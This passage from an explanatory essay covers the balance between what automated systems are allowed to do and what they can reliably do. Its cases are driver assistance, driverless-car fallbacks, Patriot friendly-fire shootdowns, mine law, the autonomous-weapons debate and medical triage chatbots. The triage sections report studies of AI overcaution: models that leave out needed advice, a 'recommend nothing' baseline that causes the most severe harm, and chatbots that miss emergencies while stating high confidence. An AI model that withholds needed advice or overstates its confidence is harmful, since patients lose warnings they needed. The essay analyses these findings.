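On highways, Nissans with partial automation were about a quarter less likely to have these crashes than those without it, but something other than the system was probably making them safer, such as better headlights or more careful owners. Their advantage was at least as large on slower roads, where drivers rarely use the system. The gap in lane-departure crashes on highways was also wider in the dark than in daylight, which fits the headlight explanation.

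By contrast, Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about half (0.51 times) the highway rear-end crash rate of Rogues without them. Emergency braking acts briefly when a driver has failed to respond, and the driver still does the ordinary work of driving, which keeps their attention on the road.

Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes in the real world, but the study does not rule out an effect. The numbers were small, with only 69 highway lane-departure crashes among Rogues with partial automation. The data did not show whether drivers had switched the system on, and the mileage figures did not separate highways from other roads. The systems were also early designs.

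Other evidence is similarly inconclusive. According to IIHS, insurance claims for the same models showed no significant further reduction from partial automation, but claims data do not record the type of road or whether the system was on. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac drivers that found less hard braking when partial automation was engaged, but also other studies that found drivers using such systems looked away from the road more often and for longer. Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of crashes, because the relevant types of crash on interstate highways made up 6 per cent of those that US police recorded in 2021.

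Better design may keep more drivers alert. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* rated only one system, from Lexus, acceptable, and the Ford model in the two fatal crashes was among those rated poor. Letting drivers share the steering may help more than monitoring them. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of four companies' systems. Some of these systems keep lane centring on when the driver adjusts the steering, and others switch it off. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed driving, but the idea fits Bainbridge's argument, since a driver who still steers has something to do besides watch.

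### What makes a fallback sound

Investigators study fallbacks after they fail, so the uneventful cases get much less attention. Driverless cars routinely stop or ask for help when their software cannot resolve a situation, and their overall record is good. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared their crashes with those of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that they would likely be reported to police in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles.

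That record is for the whole system, so it does not show how much the fallbacks contributed. Still, a car that had to guess whenever its software was uncertain would very probably crash more often. The comparison also relies on crash statistics, which leave out some of the harm that fallbacks cause, such as a stationary car delaying an ambulance.

Developers should test a fallback at the scale at which they will use it. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages, but that was little evidence of how they would work when hundreds of cars needed help on the same evening. A company could test this by simulating a surge in requests and measuring how long the last car waits. Smith and a fellow scholar, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote workers, lost communications and blocked roads, and that involve both local officials and developers.

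A fallback should also be independent of the problem that makes it necessary. The Cruise car stopped because of the mismatch between its wheels, even though its software had misjudged the collision. Remote assistance is less independent in a blackout, because a power cut can also bring down the mobile network. Smith points out that if this had happened in San Francisco, Waymo's cars could have received no help. Waymo's new blackout instructions also need a working connection, at least until they reach the cars.

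A system that asks a person for help needs a rule for what to do if no one answers. A self-driving car at a junction where the traffic lights are out could wait for a minute and then cross slowly, treating the junction as a four-way stop. This gives the car more authority when it is uncertain, so it is reasonable only for a manoeuvre that testing has shown the car can perform. A car that has hit a person should stay where it is until someone answers, however long that takes.

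Handing over to a watching person requires enough warning for that person to notice the danger, understand it and act. Exponent's analysis for Cruise put a driver's typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. At the San Antonio car's speed, the car would travel 67 to 100 metres in that time, and braking at 7 m/s² would take about another 80 metres. A warning would therefore have to come about 150 to 180 metres before the obstacle, or roughly four and a half to five and a half seconds ahead. If the sensors cannot identify a stopped car reliably at that distance, the driver has to spot it without a warning, as the Tempe operator had to. Patriot crews similarly had only seconds to judge whether a supposed missile was a friendly aircraft.

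## Weapons whose authority exceeds their ability to identify targets

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors at those it classes as threats. US Patriot units made eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by the US Army psychologist John Hawley. The engagements against friendly aircraft killed three aircrew.

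The Army gave the Patriot system more authority to fire than its ability to identify targets could support. Nobody had limited that ability on purpose, but a deliberate limit can leave a system in the same position. The case therefore shows what to expect when a system's ability falls short of its authority for any reason.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's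 pilot and navigator instantly.

The computer identified hostile missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The computer also took account of whether the object answered an identification signal. Military aircraft carry IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers a signal from the ground with a code. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the plane's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew could follow it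 only if they knew theirs had failed.

All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board found that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

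The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. The crew had more time than Uber's software had in Tempe, but they could not know that waiting was safe, and a delay might have killed them if the symbol had been right.

### The F/A-18

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they put launchers on standby while leaving units in automatic mode. This precaution contributed to the next shootdown (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

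In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. On Hawley's account, its seeker had found the aircraft while searching for the missile that did not exist.

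The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version. According to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. Investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in these incidents.

The standby order deliberately limited Patriot's authority to fire but left its ability to identify targets unchanged. The limit failed because a single order both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have kept those steps separate, but Hawley considers it too slow for ballistic missiles, which leave people little time to take part in each decision.

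### Why the crews trusted the system

Automation complacency was part of the problem, but the Army had also trained its crews to trust Patriot. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but its developers did not fully correct this, and the Army did not teach operators about it in training.

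Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle" in that setting. When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army regarded the results as a success. Afterwards the Army cut training and put less experienced people on the crews. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode.

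The operators do not deserve most of the blame. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand recommended for the officer in the F/A-18 case was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### A one-in-a-million error

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that even a very rare error would have been dangerous in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot fire units, so there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles.

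The Board did not publish an error rate, but its figures allow a simple calculation:

expected false engagements = sorties × fire units × chance of an error per sighting

If every unit had seen every sortie once, there would have been 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million sightings. An error rate of one in a million would have produced about 2.5 false engagements on average, with a 91 per cent chance of at least one. The table assumes that Patriot also engages every real missile.

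| Situation | Real missiles | Error rate | Expected false engagements | Share of engagements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003 | 9 | 1 in a million | 2.5 | 21% |
| Same flights, massed missile attack | 900 | 1 in a million | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| Iraq in 2003, better identification | 9 | 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 3% |

The actual share was two in eleven, or 18 per cent. This is close to the figure in the top row, but partly by luck. No unit could see every sortie, and each unit would have looked at the same aircraft many times. Errors also cluster, since an aircraft with a broken IFF can look suspicious to every battery it passes.

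A missile symbol on the screen was much weaker evidence of a real missile in Iraq than it would have been in a massed attack, even though the software was the same. The Board likewise described the largely automatic protocol as suited to heavy missile attacks but a poor match for this war. A system can therefore tell friend from foe well enough for automatic fire in one war but not in another.

The overall figure also combines two kinds of alarm with different results. Ten of the engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those were correct. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case is too few to give an error rate, but it supports the British board's view that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Army could have restricted automatic fire, or self-defence shots, against supposed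 anti-radiation missiles without changing the defence against ballistic missiles.

Some evidence suggests that Patriot units could hold fire when they had good information. A Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that the units left six other Iraqi missiles alone because of where the missiles would land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

Testing could not easily have shown that Patriot was safe enough. To be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million independent sightings without an error. That is more than the whole war provided, even on the generous count above. Testers would have had to rely on simulation, which can leave out conditions that cause mistakes, such as interference between radars.

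### Cutting authority and adding ability

Some of the remedies proposed or adopted reduced what Patriot could do without approval, and others improved the information available to it or its crew.

| Remedy | Source | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| More operator control over firing | Defense Science Board | Cuts the system's authority |
| No firing without Air Force permission, even in self-defence | US Air Force, after the F/A-18 | Cuts the authority of both system and crew |
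| Repairs to Mode 4 IFF | Defense Science Board | Adds ability |
| Shared tracking data from other radars, ships and aircraft | Defense Science Board | Adds ability |
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | RAF board of inquiry | Adds ability to reject false matches |
| Cockpit warnings for every kind of IFF failure | RAF Strike Command | Adds ability, for the aircrew |
| Training with confusing and unexpected cases | Defense Science Board | Adds ability, for the Patriot crew |
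| Safe corridors for returning aircraft | Defense Science Board | Exposes fewer aircraft to error |

The crew that fired on the Tornado already controlled the decision and had a minute to make it, so more operator control would not by itself have saved the aircraft. They fired because their screen showed a missile and they had almost nothing to check it against. Moving authority from a machine to a person helps if the person has information the machine lacks. In this case, that would have required a link to headquarters or training the crew to doubt the symbol on their screen.

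The Air Force's rule was the most drastic remedy. Crews often have too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule left Patriot unable to defend anyone against those missiles. Hawley said it "took Patriot out of the fight". The units did not fire again during the campaign, and by luck Iraq sent no more missiles for them to intercept. If the rule had applied from the first day, it might have saved both aircraft, but some of the nine missiles might have reached the places Patriot was protecting.

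Improving identification reduces mistaken shots without giving up correct ones, but it takes longer and costs more than cutting the weapon's authority. The Board was puzzled that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and no one had found the resolve to fix it. Until the repairs are complete, cutting authority may be the best option, particularly where friendly aircraft are common and enemy missiles are rare.

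By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right, and it was teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. He still thought a high level of automation was clearly necessary against a large number of missiles arriving together, because operators who intervened too much could be overwhelmed.

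### Landmines and a capability floor in law

The landmine is the simplest weapon that triggers itself. *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) defines a mine as a munition designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or a vehicle". An anti-personnel mine responds to a footstep or a pull on a wire, and it cannot tell a soldier from a child. The last human decision is where to lay the mine, and the person who chose the spot may have left years before anyone steps there.

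A mine has full authority to detonate but almost no ability to identify its target. Most states have responded by giving up anti-personnel mines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits them altogether, so no improvement in their sensors would make them lawful for the states that have joined.

The cluster munitions treaty, which does not apply to mines, takes a different approach by exempting some weapons from its ban. Cluster munitions scatter small explosive charges, or submunitions, over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill people long afterwards, much as mines do. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition if it meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target object. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation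 feature.

The last three conditions set a minimum level of capability. A simple submunition that explodes wherever it lands is illegal, but one that can look for a target may be legal. The rule therefore gives weapons makers a reason to add capability, whereas a cap would limit it. The deactivating feature also ends the weapon's authority after a time by using up a part the weapon needs, such as a battery. This can make the weapon safe even if the self-destruct mechanism fails.

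This minimum standard is fairly low. A "single target object" could be a bus or a tank, and the wording does not require the submunition to tell them apart. The article also specifies what the submunition is designed to do but sets no maximum error rate, so a weapon could comply and still pick the wrong target fairly often. The limits on number and weight provide some protection by restricting how many targets one munition can attack.

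### Could better recognition spare civilians?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait longer before firing. It does not become angry or seek revenge, and it may combine information from more sensors than a person can. Arkin does not think current machines are ready, and he has supported holding back such weapons until they can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers do.

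The Tornado case gives this argument some support. The Patriot crew fired partly to save themselves, and a short wait would probably have revealed the mistake. If no one had been near the battery, waiting could have been an acceptable risk. But a real missile could have destroyed the radar and left the troops it protected without a defence, so removing the crew would have reduced the danger of waiting without eliminating it.

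The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that better target recognition would not be enough. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A camera may correctly identify a man with a rifle but not whether he is a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender. Whether an attack on a bridge is excessive depends partly on the bridge's military value that day, which an image cannot show. The Red Cross also holds that people, not machines, bear these legal duties. It has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and for restrictions on the rest.

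Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on these weapons, also object on moral grounds. They argue that a machine that selects a person to kill reduces that person to data, however accurate the machine is. A capability floor therefore can't resolve their objection.

Much of the disagreement depends on the target and the setting. A weapon that intercepts missiles over the open sea needs good recognition but little moral judgement, so test results could largely settle whether it is acceptable. Good recognition does much less to make a weapon acceptable in a town, where fighters and civilians look alike. Arkin's comparison with human soldiers is a fair way to measure civilian deaths, but it requires evidence from realistic conditions, and a good average could hide a type of error that no soldier would make.

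### Reliability and friendly fire in 2026

These questions were disputed publicly in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, though it accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. This argument is about competence, so it would weaken if the systems became reliable enough. Models have improved considerably since then, but success at office or programming tasks is poor evidence of how often a model would misidentify an aircraft. Even one mistake in a million may be too many, as the Patriot figures show.

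Days after that dispute came to a head, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to the argument over autonomous weapons and reported that most people suspected a Patriot battery.

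Later evidence suggests that a pilot was responsible. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the jets. TWZ could not confirm this but thought it consistent with the damage to one of them (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*). A US official told the Journal that one pilot had launched three missiles, according to EurAsian Times (2026). In June, men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, but they had an obvious motive to take credit (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). By late September, public information still did not fully explain the misidentification, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

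If the reports are right, the incident is a warning against assuming that a person in control will identify targets correctly, not an example of AI choosing the wrong target. On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Central Command's preliminary assessment (Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The assessment does not explain how the mistake happened or what part automation played. Both incidents took place amid drone and missile attacks, when friendly aircraft are easiest to confuse with threats and there is least time to check.

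In November 2026, governments met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

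*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the talks, describes how the text became weaker. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and the final version also dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Because the decision requires consensus, any one state can block binding rules later. Supporters of consensus might reply that a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the most advanced weapons, but a weak agreement that includes those powers may not restrain them much either.

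Any requirement for human control would need a precise definition. American air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a rule of "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy the rule. A useful rule would specify how much time operators must have, what information they must have besides the weapon's own classification, and how often they must show in tests that they can recognise a false target.

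## Restricting what a medical system recommends

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when people arrive at an emergency department, and many people now ask a chatbot to do it at home. A developer can restrict such a chatbot, for example by stopping it from naming diagnoses or suggesting tests, or by letting it advise people to go to hospital only when the evidence is strong.

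Restrictions on what a medical system recommends are meant to prevent bad advice, but a patient's illness continues whether or not the system gives advice. For example, untreated diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, can kill a person with diabetes. A chatbot that withholds a warning about it makes an error of omission, and the patient may die unless someone else warns them in time.

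### The harm of recommending nothing

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm AI advice could do if doctors simply followed it. They first posted the paper in December 2025, and their revised version focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

The researchers adapted 100 cases from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and added 1,000 variants with extra details that should not change the advice. Language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and doctors reduced these to 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. Three doctors then rated every option on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

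The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything. It could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any of the language models. The adviser is an easy standard to beat, since a doctor without an AI system would still do something, but its score does show that a system cannot become safe just by recommending less.

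The omission figure depends partly on the scoring. The language model that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it but didn't state it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The scores measure agreement with experts on selected cases, not injuries to patients.

Sometimes the safest advice is to withhold a treatment. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro described a cautious second attempt as reasonable. The graders preferred GPT-5.5's answer, which withheld the drug but also gave the doctor a next step.

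### How much restraint is best

The December 2025 version of the paper gave each model three scores. Safety measured how well it avoided harmful errors of both kinds, Completeness measured how many of the needed actions it recommended, and Restraint measured how much it refrained from recommending actions of doubtful value. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint and lower at either extreme. A control that recommended nothing did worse per case than every model tested.

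The revision keeps the comparison with recommending nothing and the finding that omissions dominate. It drops the Restraint score and the inverted U, so the inverted U is weaker evidence than the other two results.

Other results in the revision are compatible with the curve. Nearly all the models were better at avoiding inappropriate actions than at covering appropriate ones, which suggests they recommended too little. When the researchers added instructions that encouraged complete advice, the general-purpose models improved but the clinical tools got worse. Wu and colleagues think the clinical tools already had carefully tailored instructions. A developer therefore needs to know whether a system currently recommends too much or too little before making it more cautious.

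### A stricter rule in numbers

The best rule is often neither the strictest nor the most lenient. Suppose 10,000 people describe worrying symptoms to a chatbot, and 200 of them are having an emergency. The chatbot estimates each person's risk and sends everyone above a threshold to an emergency department. A stricter rule sets the threshold higher.

The last two columns of the table show the total harm, counting each needless visit as one unit. A missed emergency counts as 20 units in one column and 100 in the other.

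| Rule | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Harm if a miss counts as 20 | Harm if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 200 | 0 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Strict threshold | 40 | 490 | 1,290 | 4,490 |
| Loose threshold | 10 | 1,960 | 2,160 | 2,960 |
| Send everybody | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Compared with the loose threshold, the strict one prevents 1,470 needless visits but misses 30 more emergencies, or one for every 49 visits prevented. The strict threshold is better only if a missed emergency does less harm than 49 needless visits. That seems unlikely for a heart attack, but it may be true of a condition that worsens slowly enough for the patient to ask again.

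Whether users follow the advice can change which rule gets more people with emergencies to hospital. Under the loose rule, about 91 per cent of the people the chatbot sends to hospital do not need to go. If users learn this and a fifth of those with emergencies ignore the advice, only 152 of them get to hospital, compared with 160 under the strict rule if everyone follows it.

A more capable system can reduce both under-triage and over-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7 per cent of the time and over-triaged 5.3 per cent, compared with 13.3 and 7.3 per cent for Grok 4.1. The differences in over-triage could be due to chance, but ChatGPT-5.5 clearly did not avoid missed emergencies by sending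 many more people to hospital.

A rule that refers a case to a person whenever the system is unsure works only if the system's confidence falls when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time, so a rule based on reported confidence would have caught none of them. It would also have referred few cases overall, because the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6 per cent of all their ratings.

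### Doctors who leave out good advice

A developer can also limit a medical system by having it advise a doctor, who then decides. Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement in a randomised trial of 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor wrote management plans for six of the consultation cases: two with only conventional resources, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The researchers scored the plans the same way as the AI systems' answers.

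The doctors did better when they had access to AI, but their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. When they used the assistant, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' own plans and the assistant's.

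Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which rewards completeness. A doctor may not write down routine counselling, or may not consider it part of the task. Still, requiring a doctor's approval can screen out good advice as well as bad, and tests of the AI system alone would not detect these omissions.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

When a chatbot advises patients directly, no doctor is there to correct it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health assistant for the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

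The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, covering 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They presented every vignette in 16 ways, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Half the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency, and the table shows how ChatGPT Health did on those.

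| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies, each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 65 per cent of its responses to non-urgent cases, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

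The 52 per cent comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses.

In its explanation of one asthma case, the system correctly identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but concluded that the patient was not in immediate danger. It may have given this sign too little weight.

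Test results helped mainly with mild cases. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than needed in 95 per cent of its responses to non-urgent cases when it had no test results, compared with 34 per cent when it had them. It usually recommended that a patient with a sore throat see a doctor unless they already had a negative test for a bacterial infection, which is fairly sensible for a system with limited information. Test results did not significantly change how well it handled emergencies.

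The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner directing users to a suicide and crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger. It also appeared less reliably for patients who had identified a method than for those who had not. One of the researchers described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

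None of this shows that capability limits caused the missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not compare versions of ChatGPT Health with and without a restriction. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, but they did not test it with a larger one. They suspect that the system favours the middle of the scale, possibly because its training data contained too few extreme cases.

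### The test's own restrictions

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company intends users to add context through follow-up questions, according to Digital Health Insights. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that a system that misses emergencies in clear, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better with the partial ones patients give.

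The test itself required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much such restrictions matter. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave six other models the plain version of each of the original 60 vignettes. They also rewrote the vignettes as a patient might write them. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

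| Wording | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the test's other rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 50% |

Removing the restriction on answers made the models look worse. Most of their free-text answers were conditional. For ketoacidosis, they typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The researchers used two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate the free-text answers on the four-point scale, and both often rated this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of the answers to the emergency cases considered them appropriate and safe.

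An earlier experiment that described an asthma attack differently had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to 25. Two Claude models got every run right in both formats. Limiting a system to a few fixed answers can therefore keep it from giving good advice or make that advice firmer, depending on the case and the model.

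Given this criticism, the 52 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. The doctor who checked the replication also disagreed that the asthma cases were clear emergencies. But the other models' results do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and it under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 responses. The criticism also applies less to the crisis banner, which the platform displays separately from the answer.

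Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the system can ask questions and receive scripted answers. That would show whether a system that says "check your ketones" gives the right advice once the patient has checked. It would still not account for what real patients forget to mention.

### When members of the public ask

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied that problem with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any other method they liked, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

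Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5 per cent and below 44.2 per cent. The control group was significantly better than the people using models at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing what to do. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

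In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, users began by giving the model only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answers. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

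The participants were imagining an illness, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions. But a longer list of possibilities may not help the public as much as it helps a doctor. Only 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the users' final lists were slightly more accurate, at 38.7 per cent. A short answer with one clear instruction may be safer for someone who cannot judge which suggestion matters.

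### The case for restraint

Needless tests can harm patients directly, and a false alarm often leads to further tests. Needless visits also harm other people. A doctor told Fox News that over-triage can overwhelm emergency departments and delay care for those who need it. The 1,470 extra visits in the worked example would matter little spread across 100 hospitals but could swamp one. Wu and colleagues asked their experts to rate only medical harm to the patient, not costs or effects on the health system, so their results probably understate the benefits of restraint.

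A chatbot can also give false reassurance. Someone with chest pain who would have called an ambulance may stay at home because a chatbot called the pain mild. For that person, a refusal to judge the symptoms would have been safer. Bean and colleagues' results partly support this argument, because people chose the right action about as often without the models as with them.

Accountability is another reason to restrict what a medical system recommends. A doctor who tells a patient to wait can examine them, follow up and answer for the decision. A chatbot's maker may say its product is not for diagnosis, but people use such products for triage anyway, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out. The disclaimer does little to reduce the system's responsibility in practice, and it makes it less clear who answers for a mistake.

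These are good reasons to restrict some advice, but a refusal helps only if the user can get help elsewhere. Digital Health Insights reported that about 70 per cent of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. A chatbot that refuses to assess breathlessness at 2 am should at least direct the user to an emergency service.

Developers could restrict a medical chatbot's reassurances more tightly than its warnings. They might let it recommend urgent care on moderate evidence but require much stronger evidence before it tells someone with a dangerous symptom to stay at home. This would increase needless visits, so it makes most sense for conditions in which a few hours' delay can be fatal.

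### How US rules treat urgent advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to oversee. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four conditions:

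- It does not analyse medical images or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
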